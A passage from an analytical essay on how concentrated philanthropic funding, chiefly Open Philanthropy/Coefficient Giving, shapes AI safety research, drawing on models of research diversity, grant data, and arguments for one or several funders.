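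Moskovitz also didn't think he could hand the responsibility to someone else. He had once proposed giving money to independent grantmakers, but Open Philanthropy's staff persuaded him that critics would still blame him for whatever the grantmakers funded. He gave the example of a 2019 Good Ventures grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for the attorney, but many people in the city associated him with the attorney even after a public clarification.

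Moskovitz accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that "broad strokes" had been necessary because he couldn't know every grantee. He also accepted Habryka's impression that his decisions had a chilling effect on people at Open Philanthropy, and trusted it more than his own. He wrote that this wasn't his aim and that he would try to reduce the effect. Berger conceded that the staff would lose a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, but considered it a matter of judgment whether the change was "huge".

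Moskovitz and Habryka largely agreed about Moskovitz's role as sole funder. Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. Habryka reported that the staff had discouraged him from working on projects meant to bring in other funders. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and took a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

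Almost all the evidence about chilling effects is testimony from people with a stake in the matter. Habryka's organization had lost its funding, and he thinks Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures do more harm than good. Moskovitz was defending his own decision. The published announcements show that Good Ventures left some areas, that its leaders made the choice, and that it later reopened part of what it had closed, but not how many people avoided a topic or kept a criticism to themselves.

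Muehlhauser offered some evidence against a general chilling effect on criticism. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. A colleague also collected examples of staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies, though two people on the list turned out not to be grantees. These examples show that some people feel free to speak, but such a list can't include those who stayed silent. Habryka's conversations have the opposite bias, because people with complaints are more likely to seek him out.

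Coefficient Giving's records could settle part of the question. If applications from groups working near the closed areas fell after June 2024 while other applications kept rising, the unclear boundaries probably discouraged people from applying. An anonymous survey of researchers could show which topics they had avoided and whether they had correctly guessed what Good Ventures would fund.

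## Does concentrated funding narrow research?

Habryka feared that researchers would avoid conclusions their main funder disliked. A field can also narrow without anyone feeling afraid, if people simply work on whatever they can get paid for. What would suffer is the field's intellectual diversity, meaning the range of research approaches and assumptions that people are pursuing. The argument that a dominant funder reduces it has four premises:

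- A field makes more progress if its researchers try varied approaches.
- Researchers follow the money.
- One funder's judgments are correlated, so a mistake about an approach hits every project that uses it.
- Other donors don't fill the gaps.

If all four are true, a field like AI safety will neglect some good ideas as long as one funder dominates it. Each is true only under certain conditions.

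### When a field should split its efforts

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models, and they all agree that the photographs are more promising. If every chemist therefore uses the photographs, nobody builds models, and the whole community fails when the photographs don't reveal the structure.

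In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* researchers working on it is

*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to extra researchers. The first few people add a lot and later ones add less. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work, so their chances add up. With *N* researchers in total, the best number to put on the first method is

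*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*

The field should divide its researchers between the two methods if ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ measure how promising the methods are, *k* is how quickly they respond to effort, and *N* is the number of researchers. This condition is more likely to hold if *N* or *k* is large, or if the methods are about equally promising.

Suppose there are 20 researchers, the first method has a limit of 60% and the second 30%, and *k* is 0.2.

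| How researchers choose | On method 1 | On method 2 | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 59% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76% |
| A planner maximizes the field's chance | 12 | 8 | 79% |

In the middle row, everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize. A researcher on a crowded method can therefore gain by leaving it, and the selfish researchers do almost as well as the planner could.

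A dominant funder can weaken this incentive, because researchers need an income while they compete for a prize. If the funder pays only for the method it considers better, everyone works on that method, as in the top row. If that method is actually the worse one, the chance of success falls to 29%. But a funder that understood the problem could pay for 12 researchers on one method and 8 on the other, which is a better split than prize-seekers reach by themselves.

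Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. A researcher who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so everyone can get stuck on the method they already use. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once, and a large funder could do the same. But if a field has too few people to get the most out of even one method, everyone should work on the better one. AI safety might have been that short of people in 2017, when it had about $9 million a year, but this is much less plausible with $1.9 billion expected.

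### Agreement that comes too early

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each method is. In practice, researchers find out by trying methods, and a field can stop trying one too soon. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) studies this problem with a model from economics. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who know that an old drug works half the time. A new drug works 50.1% of the time, but as far as the doctors know, it could be 49.9%.

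1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Each prescribes the drug they prefer to 1,000 patients.
3. Each sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and updates their confidence by Bayes' rule.
4. They repeat this until everyone uses the old drug, or until everyone is almost sure that the new one is better.

Doctors who return to the old drug learn nothing more about the new one, so if a run of unlucky results leads everyone to abandon the new drug, no further evidence can bring them back. In Zollman's model, doctors who each saw the results of only two neighbors were slower to agree than doctors who saw everyone's, but more often right. A run of misleading results reached only a few of them, and the rest kept testing the new drug. In a 2010 version of the model, doctors who started with stubborn opinions gave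 the group similar protection.

In these models, variety helps because it lasts long enough for the group to test the options and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of helping groups solve problems work this way.

A dominant funder can have the same effect as a network in which all researchers see each other's results. If early results persuade the funder that an approach is weak, everyone using it may lose funding at about the same time, and then nobody produces the evidence that could have changed the funder's mind.

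The benefit of limiting contact between researchers depends on how hard the problem is. Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with different settings. For ten doctors, the advantage of seeing only neighbors' results shrank to under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, those who saw everyone's results found the better drug 99.1% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while those who saw only their neighbors' results always found it but took an average of 1,977. Limited contact helped noticeably only when researchers were few, data were scarce and the options were nearly equal.

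AI safety has often looked like that, since it has few clear results and people disagree about what would count as one. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real fields the model fits. They also point out that researchers who keep exploring an unpromising theory give the same protection, without anyone having to ignore good data. A funder could pay a few people to keep exploring such a theory.

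The favorite historical example of early agreement is doubtful. In 1954 the prominent gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. In the usual account, his study stopped research on whether bacteria cause ulcers for about thirty years, until two researchers found the bacterium responsible. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed English-language publications from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already given up on the bacterial theory. Early supporters had blamed the wrong bacteria, others couldn't repeat their results, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work.

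Ulcer research therefore seems to have narrowed without a single overwhelming study, for reasons that looked sound at the time. The narrowing was still a mistake, so even if AI safety researchers drop an approach because of the evidence, it can be worth paying somebody to continue it.

### A funder that can judge only familiar work

These models leave out funders. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds one central funder that decides who can work. Possible projects are points on a map, where nearby points are similar projects and a point's height is the value of its result. Scientists receive grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, they move to the best neighboring project and compete with newcomers for more money. About one applicant in five succeeds.

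The funder can judge a project only if it lies within two steps of something that scientists have already tried. This limit reflects research in which reviewers marked down unfamiliar proposals. Avin compared several ways of choosing grants over 50 simulated years:

- peer review, which picks the best projects among those the funder can judge;
- a lottery among all applicants;
- renewing the original scientists forever;
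- a mixture that Avin calls triage, which spends half the money on the best familiar projects and gives out the other half by lottery among unfamiliar ones.

On large maps, the lottery produced more valuable research than peer review, even though it ignored the funder's knowledge of quality. Peer review kept sending researchers back to well-explored areas. It improved as the funder learned to judge less familiar projects, but triage still did slightly better when the funder could see four or five steps away.

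The model probably makes lotteries look better than they would be in practice. All its scientists are equally able and finish their projects, so a lottery never funds someone incompetent. A public lottery for AI safety money would attract plenty of weak applications, and the funder would have to remove the worst before drawing names.

Every version of the simulation has only one funder. The research narrows because of that funder's limited view and its rule for choosing projects, and a single funder that used triage would keep exploring. Coefficient Giving takes a small step in this direction by allowing up to 10% of a program officer's grants to go ahead without senior staff finding them convincing. But the same officer still picks the projects, and an officer who looks for founders at the field's own conferences will mostly meet people who do familiar work.

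Avin's account also suggests a limit to how far researchers adapt their work to funders' preferences. A scientist applying for a grant has to balance what seems interesting against what a funder might accept, but has much more freedom once the money has arrived. A three-year general grant therefore leaves more room for variety than three one-year project grants, even if they all come from the same funder.

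### Changing a field by choosing whom to support

A funder can change what a field believes without changing any researcher's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks.

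Drug companies funded researchers who already believed in the quick method, such as Morganroth, which let them publish more, organize conferences and advise regulators. When another researcher who used the method began to find dangerous side effects, the companies canceled his contracts. The quick method became standard even among cardiologists who took no company money. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

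Holman and Bruner reproduced the effect in a simulation of 20 honest researchers choosing between treatments that work 50% and 45% of the time. The researchers use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better. A company pays the researchers who use those methods to run more trials, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of the most productive researchers. Even modest payments made the field less likely to settle on the better treatment.

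An independent funder made things worse if it supported the most productive researchers, because the company's money had helped make them productive. It helped only if it ignored the work the company had paid for.

A funder can narrow a field just by consistently preferring one way of working. It doesn't have to want a particular answer, as a drug company does, and a philanthropic funder of AI safety research presumably wants the right one. If a dominant funder favors some kind of research because it is easier to judge, the people who do it will publish more and train more newcomers. A second funder that goes by publications will then conclude that they are the strongest applicants, and its money will leave the same gaps unfilled.

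### Malaria research and the Gates Foundation

In February 2008 the *New York Times* reported on a memo in which Arata Kochi, head of the World Health Organization's malaria program, complained to the organization's director-general that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He called many leading malaria scientists a "cartel" whose funding was linked, so that each had an interest in protecting the others' work. This, he said, made it harder for the organization to get independent reviews. He also objected to pressure to recommend giving infants regular doses of a malaria drug, a strategy that foundation-backed researchers had studied.

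Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health program, rejected this. He said that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review.

Kochi's evidence was mainly about reviewers. If most experts on a subject depend on one funder, their opinions can be correlated even when nobody tells them what to say, so asking five of them provides less information than it seems to. That is a serious problem for an agency that has to give independent advice. Kochi's evidence is much weaker support for the claim that malaria researchers had abandoned good ideas. Kochi was also defending his own agency's authority against a rich newcomer. The World Health Organization itself recommended the infant treatment in 2010 for some parts of Africa, which makes it less likely that the foundation's money had been supporting a bad idea.

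The foundation also brought a great deal of new money to malaria, and new money can make a field look narrower without taking anything away. Suppose that ten approaches receive $1 million each and a funder adds $20 million to each of two. *H*, the sum of squared shares, rises from 0.10 to 0.36, about what it would be if the field had only three equal approaches. But the other eight still have $1 million each. They shrink only if their researchers or existing donors leave for the better-funded approaches.

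The argument that concentrated funding narrows research depends heavily on whether researchers leave other topics for the funded ones. If a funder recruits physicists and programmers from outside the field, its preferred topics can grow while the others stay as they were. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that many researchers had switched into safety research over the previous few years. Some presumably came for the funding, but they still added to the field's variety if nobody already in it left an unpopular topic to join them.

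### Fields that lost a leader

Researchers can also defer to a leader who doesn't control their money. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders were alive. After a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work and were more likely than usual to write highly cited papers.

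Good alternatives therefore existed while the leaders were alive, but fewer people pursued them. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leaders had personally blocked outsiders' grants or papers. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge them, although fewer entered the field where the leader's collaborators held influential positions, such as seats on grant panels.

A dominant funder has more control over money than these scientists had, but it usually doesn't publish rival research or try to win the field's arguments. The comparison applies better to small donors than to researchers. A donor who respects Coefficient Giving's judgment may avoid approaches it has passed over, even though Coefficient would be glad for someone else to fund them.

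Many studies of "concentrated" research funding compare giving large grants to a few researchers with giving small grants to many. They don't examine the effect of having one dominant funder. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers and found that most of the arguments favored spreading the money more widely. Many of the papers also found flat or diminishing returns to larger grants. Since a dominant funder can still make many small grants, the review is a reason to look hard at the $160 million for Resolution, but not a reason to think that Coefficient Giving's share of the field is too large.

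### What Open Philanthropy's technical grants paid for

In late 2024 an outside reader counted $28 million of technical AI safety grants made that year in Open Philanthropy's public database. About 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do or how they behave. The rest went to research on how models work internally, how to make them more robust, forecasting and several other subjects. Technical grants for work other than evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

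The 68% figure is rough. The reader classified most grants from their names alone and did the count with two months left in the year. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that some approved grants weren't in the database yet. The count also left out technical training programs that a different part of Open Philanthropy had funded. If the missing grants came to $10 million and none were for evaluations, the share would drop to 50%.

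*H* for topics also depends heavily on how finely the reader divided them. If the remaining 32% was spread evenly over six subjects, *H* was 0.48, equivalent to about two equal subjects. But evaluations test for different things. Coefficient Giving cites Cybench, which tests whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks, and LAB-Bench, which it uses as an example of testing for biological risks. If the evaluations money had been split equally among four kinds of test, and each kind counted as a subject, *H* would be 0.13, equivalent to between seven and eight equal subjects.

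The reader's figures imply that grants for work other than evaluations fell from about $45 million in 2022 to $9 million in 2024. This fall is more worrying than the 68% figure. Grants missing from the data could explain some of it, but probably not most.

Part of the explanation is that Open Philanthropy had asked for evaluations. The staff member who replied said many of the technical grants came from its request for proposals on benchmarks. That fits the idea that researchers choose topics that attract funding, although some applicants may have wanted to do this work anyway. The staff member defended the choice by arguing that tests of dangerous abilities could persuade people to put costly safeguards in place. Critics answered that knowing when a dangerous system has arrived doesn't make it safe.

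The rest of the explanation has more to do with staffing than with beliefs about research. Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the team back too much over the previous year or two, partly because it was hard to hire people with the right technical background. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

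His second point is open to the same doubt as Muehlhauser's point about the shortage of conservative policy groups, because people who saw the main funder paying for little besides evaluations may never have turned their ideas into projects.

Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to expand its funding for technical AI safety work. It already believed that advances in AI were making this work more valuable, but in 2025 it was still "playing catch-up". This is the clearest case in AI safety of one funder's error affecting a whole field. The mistake was broader because it concerned how much technical work to fund and how quickly, so it held back many approaches at once.

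Other donors filled only part of the gap. Even in 2025, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $15 million in total, less than half of the estimated fall in Open Philanthropy's other technical grants. One critic thought the gap might be hard to notice, because such a large funder gives people the impression that it has technical research covered.

But small donors may not need to match a fall of that size. In the Kitcher example, if the dominant funder puts all 20 researchers on the first method, a 21st adds only 0.2 percentage points to the field's chance of success, while the first person on the neglected method adds 5.4. A donor who paid for five people to work on the neglected method would raise the chance from 59% to 78%. This works only if that method doesn't need a large team to get started and the donor hasn't taken the funder's lack of interest as evidence against the method.

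### The change in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy published a much broader request for proposals, with plans to spend about $40 million on 21 research areas. These included attacks on models' safeguards, signs of deception, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, theoretical work on how training shapes AI systems, and ambitious new ideas about controlling AI far more capable than people. The last two areas partly answered critics who had complained that Open Philanthropy funded little besides experiments.

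A broad invitation doesn't guarantee a broad set of grants, because applicants may crowd into the same few areas. Open Philanthropy's staff time also remained limited. It accepted late applications for three months after the April deadline, but set a high bar for them and warned that replies would be slow, because most of its staff had moved on to other stages of the project.

The largest grants of 2026 are also not mainly for benchmarks. Resolution will work on alignment, and Redwood Research is best known for methods meant to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to get around them. The two organizations are to receive more than $230 million in total, over eight times what the reader found for all technical work in 2024.

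Funding has therefore shifted a lot in two years, and the 68% share for evaluations did not last. It is less clear whether the field has become more varied. A researcher who wants to try a third approach can now point to more kinds of work that Coefficient has supported, but still needs to persuade the same small group of people. If two organizations hire many of the field's best researchers, their directors' preferences will also matter a great deal.

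### Many small funders can also crowd together

*If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) argues that a few large decision-makers can try more things than many independent ones, though people often assume the opposite. An attempt to solve a problem can fail because its approach cannot work, a risk shared by every attempt that uses that approach, or because that particular attempt went badly.

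Suppose approach A has a 60% chance of being sound and approach B has a 50% chance. An attempt at a sound approach works half the time. Two companies can make one attempt each, and they split the prize if both succeed. If its rival chooses A, a company can expect 22.5% of the prize by also choosing A and about 21.3% by choosing B, so both choose A.

| Two attempts | Average attempt succeeds | At least one succeeds |
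|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 30% | 45% |
| One on A, one on B | 27.5% | 47.5% |

A single company making both attempts would try one of each, because it cares whether either of them works.

Arora and colleagues tested this idea on 49,866 early drug projects that 3,845 firms ran between 1996 and 2023. Where the average firm ran more projects, firms tried drugs against a wider range of biological targets. When the range was wider, at least one project was more likely to reach human trials, but the average project did worse. These are correlations, though they persisted when the researchers controlled for the number of firms and projects.

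Research can crowd into a few theories even without a dominant funder, as it did with Alzheimer's disease. Nearly 40% of the Alzheimer's drug projects that began between 1998 and 2008 relied on the theory that the protein beta-amyloid causes the disease, and almost 60% relied on that theory or one other. The drugs from the beta-amyloid work so far bring only modest benefits.

The best argument that a large funder could widen AI safety research is that a funder with hundreds of grants can use some of them to support approaches that will probably fail, while a donor who can afford only one grant may feel obliged to choose the most promising group. This advantage depends on the funder considering its grants together. If each program officer judges applications one at a time and approves whichever look best, a large funder will behave much like many donors with one grant each.

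Small firms also played an important part in the drug data, because those with a single project were more likely to try a target that nobody had tried before. Larger firms added variety by studying known but neglected targets. A drug industry with somewhat larger firms still has many firms, so the results don't show what happens when one firm supplies more than half of the money.

### When the evidence does the narrowing

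Some narrowing is a sign of success. Kitcher notes that by 1804 chemists had given up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. It had been useful for a few chemists to keep defending the theory after most had abandoned it, but nobody thinks a fifth of chemists should still defend it today. AI safety researchers have also had good reason to change direction as they learned which kinds of AI system were becoming powerful. MIRI, for example, turned away from technical research within about two years of its largest grant from Open Philanthropy.

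A list of grants can't show whether a field changed direction because it learned something or because it followed its funder. It could help to look at when researchers with other sources of income, such as those at AI companies or at universities with government grants, moved toward evaluations. If they moved before Open Philanthropy asked for evaluations, the funder was probably responding to the field. If they moved only afterwards, or not at all, the money is a more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because these researchers' employers have preferences too.

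Better evidence would come from changes in funding that were unrelated to how promising the research was. Open Philanthropy's shortage of technical grantmakers is a good candidate. If a type of project disappeared while the team was short of staff and returned after it hired more people, a lack of money had been limiting that work. Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 is a weaker test, because its leaders had doubts about the work in those areas.

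Coefficient's files on rejected applications would be even more useful, because they could show which approaches people proposed and how reviewers rated them. Someone could then follow the rejected applicants for a few years to see who found other funding, who changed topic to suit a funder, and who left the field. If most applicants with unusual ideas carried on with other funding, other donors are filling the gaps better than the totals suggest.

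To find out how correlated its staff's judgments are, Coefficient could send the same hundred applications to its own staff and to reviewers who have never worked for it or taken its money. If its staff agreed with each other much more than with the outsiders, they might share a real skill or a blind spot, and only the projects' later results could show which. Coefficient would therefore have to fund some of the projects that only the outsiders liked. It could choose these by lottery, as in Avin's triage, so that their results would be representative of that whole group.

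## One large funder or several

New donors who wanted to double the money Coefficient Giving gives away each year could give the extra money to Coefficient or build a second organization of the same size. In July 2026 Jack Lewars argued that two organizations of that size would be better than one twice as big. Lewars runs a firm that advises large donors and manages a small global health fund, and both could gain if donors divided their money among more organizations. He acknowledged this conflict of interest and told readers to discount his argument accordingly.

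### The case for a second funder

When a field has one large funder, one program officer's decision can determine whether a group survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If they could also apply to a second large funder, they could worry less about Coefficient's opinion.

He also expects people in separate organizations to guard against each other's mistakes better than the same people would in one office. Coefficient Giving partly agrees, and wrote in 2025 that other donors could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". A second funder would also partly protect the field if a scandal or a stock market crash hit the first.

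A $100 million grant deserves months of checks, but a new group asking for $100,000 may run out of money before a funder finishes them. Coefficient's public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, while Manifund's averaged about $26,000. Lewars would like small funders to find new groups, medium-sized ones to help them grow, and the largest to pay for whatever works at scale.

GiveWell expects to more than double its grants in 2026, which seems to weaken another of Lewars's arguments. He doubted that a large funder could grow that much in a year, so he feared that a large amount of new money would go unspent. It is too early to know whether GiveWell's extra grants are as good as its earlier ones.

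A second funder helps grantees only if it considers the same work. If one funder supports only technical research and the other only policy, every group still has just one funder to apply to. Lewars's two organizations would have to overlap a good deal, which means paying two sets of staff to investigate the same groups.

### Is a dominant funder a monopsony?

Lewars compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The textbook example is a town with one employer. Suppose it employs ten researchers at $100,000 each and would have to pay $105,000 to attract an eleventh. If it must then pay everyone the same, the eleventh costs $155,000, which is the $105,000 salary plus a $5,000 raise for each of the other ten. The employer therefore won't hire an eleventh researcher whose work is worth $130,000, even though that person would accept $105,000.

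A philanthropic funder doesn't keep its savings as profit, but it can spend them on other projects, so it also has some reason to keep salaries down. Coefficient has a stronger reason to fund competitive salaries, because AI companies want to hire the same researchers and a lab that pays too little will lose its staff.

The comparison works better for projects than for pay. If AI companies have no use for a nonprofit's unusual research plan, Coefficient may be the plan's only realistic buyer. Coefficient surely wants its grantees to succeed, but it also decides what counts as success. A lab that thinks a grant condition would harm its research has to accept the condition or shrink, unless it has another possible main funder.

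### What a single funder does better

Good grantmakers are scarce. If Hazell is right that AI safety has only 30 to 60 of them worldwide, a second funder of Coefficient's size would probably recruit from Coefficient. Adding that funder would then not add grantmaking skill to the field, and quite possibly not variety of opinion either. The OpenAI Foundation shows how hard it is to hire fast enough. In July 2026 it had an estimated two people working on AI safety and was expected to give $250 million by the end of the year.

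Lewars accepts that new funders would make worse grants at first. He thinks they could hire from outside the usual circles, for example among the many aid workers who have recently lost their jobs. This would help more in global health than in technical AI safety, where a grantmaker has to judge machine learning research.

Two funders can also pay for the same thing. If a lab needs $1 million and each sends it $1 million without telling the other, half of the money sits idle until the lab finds a use for it. The funders can avoid this by sharing their plans, but that takes both of them time.

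When Warren Buffett promised most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation in 2006, many people praised him for not building a second foundation that would duplicate its work. Lewars sees his decision as a cautionary tale, because a separate foundation could have checked the Gates Foundation's judgment. Both views are reasonable, since Buffett got experienced staff immediately but global health lost a possible rival to its largest private funder.

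### The unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also raises the chance that one of them will fund a harmful project. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one optimistic landowner to do it, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain why a group whose members can each act alone will act too often, even if everyone means well.

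In their model, each of *N* people estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful and each person has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each funder wrongly backs a harmful project 5% of the time. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one backs it is 23%, but the chance that a majority do is only about 0.1%.

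The same arithmetic also helps good projects get funded. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project 30% of the time, three independent funders will all reject it only 2.7% of the time.

Real funders read the same papers and ask the same experts, so their mistakes are not independent. The middle row of the table assumes that the funders all reach the same verdict on half of all projects and judge the rest independently.

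| How often the funders think alike | At least one of five backs a harmful project | Most of the five back it | All of three reject a good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 23% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| On half of projects | 14% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Always | 5% | 5% | 30% |

Several funders who always think alike are no better or worse than one. The more alike they think, the smaller the risks and benefits of having several funders instead of one.

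Whether more funders are worth the risk depends on how bad the harmful projects are. Going from one funder to three independent ones raises the chance that a harmful project gets funded from 5% to 14%, and cuts the chance that a good one goes unfunded from 30% to 2.7%. If one project in ten is harmful, three funders do better than one unless the harm from a harmful project is more than about 27 times the benefit from a good one. If the funders think alike on half of projects, this threshold stays the same, because both effects shrink in proportion. Most research grants are probably well below the threshold, but a project that might help someone build a dangerous weapon could easily be above it.

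Funders can reduce the danger without merging. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they share their reasoning, hold a vote, or each set a higher bar when others could also act. In the example, a project that one funder likes has less than a 1% chance of being harmful, but the chance rises to 44% if the funder learns that four others independently judged the project and turned it down. The funder should worry much less if the four declined because the project was outside their scope, so funders would have to tell each other their reasons.

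In the model, a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, so Lewars isn't quite right that none of the paper's remedies puts a single person in charge. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend this rule, mainly because nothing would correct the tallest person's mistakes, and a majority vote does better. In the example, a majority of five independent funders would reject 16% of good projects, compared with 30% for one funder, and would almost never back a harmful one. But a vote would block a good project that only one of the five understood.

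The reverse of the unilateralist's curse can occur when a project needs every funder's consent, because one mistaken refusal is enough to stop it. If a lab needs money from all three funders to open, and each independently rejects 30% of good projects, a good lab fails to open 66% of the time. A funder that never pays more than half of a budget can therefore unintentionally give other funders a veto.

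The historical record is a reason not to worry too much about lone funders. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that a rule against acting alone might have done harm on balance. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent thinking far more than modern science does. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply to them on their concession. A grant is also easier to undo than the release of an invasive species, since a funder can decline to renew it.

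### Several judges for one fortune

A donor can have several independent judges without several organizations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process":

1. Each recommender, an outside expert who evaluates applications, estimates how much good the first dollar would do at each group and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
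2. The recommenders read each other's notes and discuss their disagreements. They vote on which topics to discuss first, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and can then change their estimates.
3. The funder makes the same kind of estimate about the recommenders, based on how much the funder trusts each one.
4. Software hands out the money in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, who passes it to the group that recommender values most.
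5. The funder makes any final adjustments.

An enthusiastic recommender can therefore get a group funded without persuading the others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists how much each panel of recommenders gave. The six-person main panel gave $12,000 to PIBBSS, a research organization, while a three-person panel concerned with freedom gave it about $1 million. SecureDNA got $1.4 million from the main panel and $77,000 from the freedom panel. If there had been only one panel, either PIBBSS or SecureDNA would probably have received very little.

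These gaps may exaggerate the disagreement, because recommenders can pass over a group that others are already funding. Conflicts of interest can also create gaps. MIRI got $46,000 from the main panel and $1.56 million from the freedom panel, but MIRI's president was on the main panel and presumably didn't judge his own organization.

All $34.3 million in that round came from Jaan Tallinn. The S-process gave applicants several judges but would not have protected them if Tallinn had lost his money or interest. By contrast, if twenty donors follow Coefficient's advice, the field gains twenty more sources of money but no new judgment about where the money should go.

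### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, opens a version of the S-process to many funders. Funders can see every application and most evaluations before promising money (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). They rank projects, or evaluators they trust, in order of preference. If two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

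Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, in proportion to their budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so the first pays about $67,000 in total and the second about $83,000. They can't fund the project twice by accident, and neither can veto the other's grant.

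The rule still has a free-riding problem because it rewards a funder for hiding its enthusiasm. If the first funder left the project off its list, the second would pay the whole $150,000 and the first would have $67,000 more for other things. Funders can respond to each other's changes before a round closes, which should discourage the most obvious cases.

For the first round, Habryka tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz and about $9 million from six other sources. Tallinn's share depended on other funders putting up another $10 million. These sources are not fully separate, because Caleb Parikh runs both the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which were to give about $2 million each.

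The evaluators overlap as well. Two of the seven confirmed for the first round came from MIRI. One of those two, Nate Soares, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had also been recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz mentions having taken part in the older fund's process four times. Their experience is useful, but a group that both processes reject may have failed to persuade some of the same people twice.

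### Regrantors and independent advisers

In regranting, a funder gives somebody else a budget to hand out as they see fit. Manifund's regrantors decide independently, publish their grants and can get money to a project within days. This suits a researcher who needs $20,000 by next month, and it lets a large funder reach people its own staff would never meet.

Lightcone Commons lets regrantors earn their budgets back. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next funding round allocates to that project goes to the regrantor's budget instead. Regrantors can therefore keep making grants only if others come to like the projects they pick. This limits the damage from bad judgment, but it also encourages regrantors to guess what the evaluators will approve. A funder that wants unusual projects should refill some budgets even when the funding round doesn't, and Habryka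 encourages funders to do so for grants that turn out well.

Regrantors still depend on the funder that supplied their budgets. Moskovitz decided against regranting for much of his own giving because critics would blame him for the regrantors' choices. A donor with the same worry might prefer an adviser, since the donor still approves each grant.

Coefficient has named Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as advisers that work independently of it. They help the field most when they disagree with Coefficient. An adviser that mainly recommends Coefficient's favorite projects still saves donors time, but donors could get much the same advice from Coefficient.

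### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety briefly had a second very large funder in 2022. The FTX Future Fund opened in February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. Its head, Nick Beckstead, had helped investigate Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

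FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honor many of the grants it had promised. The bankruptcy estate later asked some grantees to return money they had already received.

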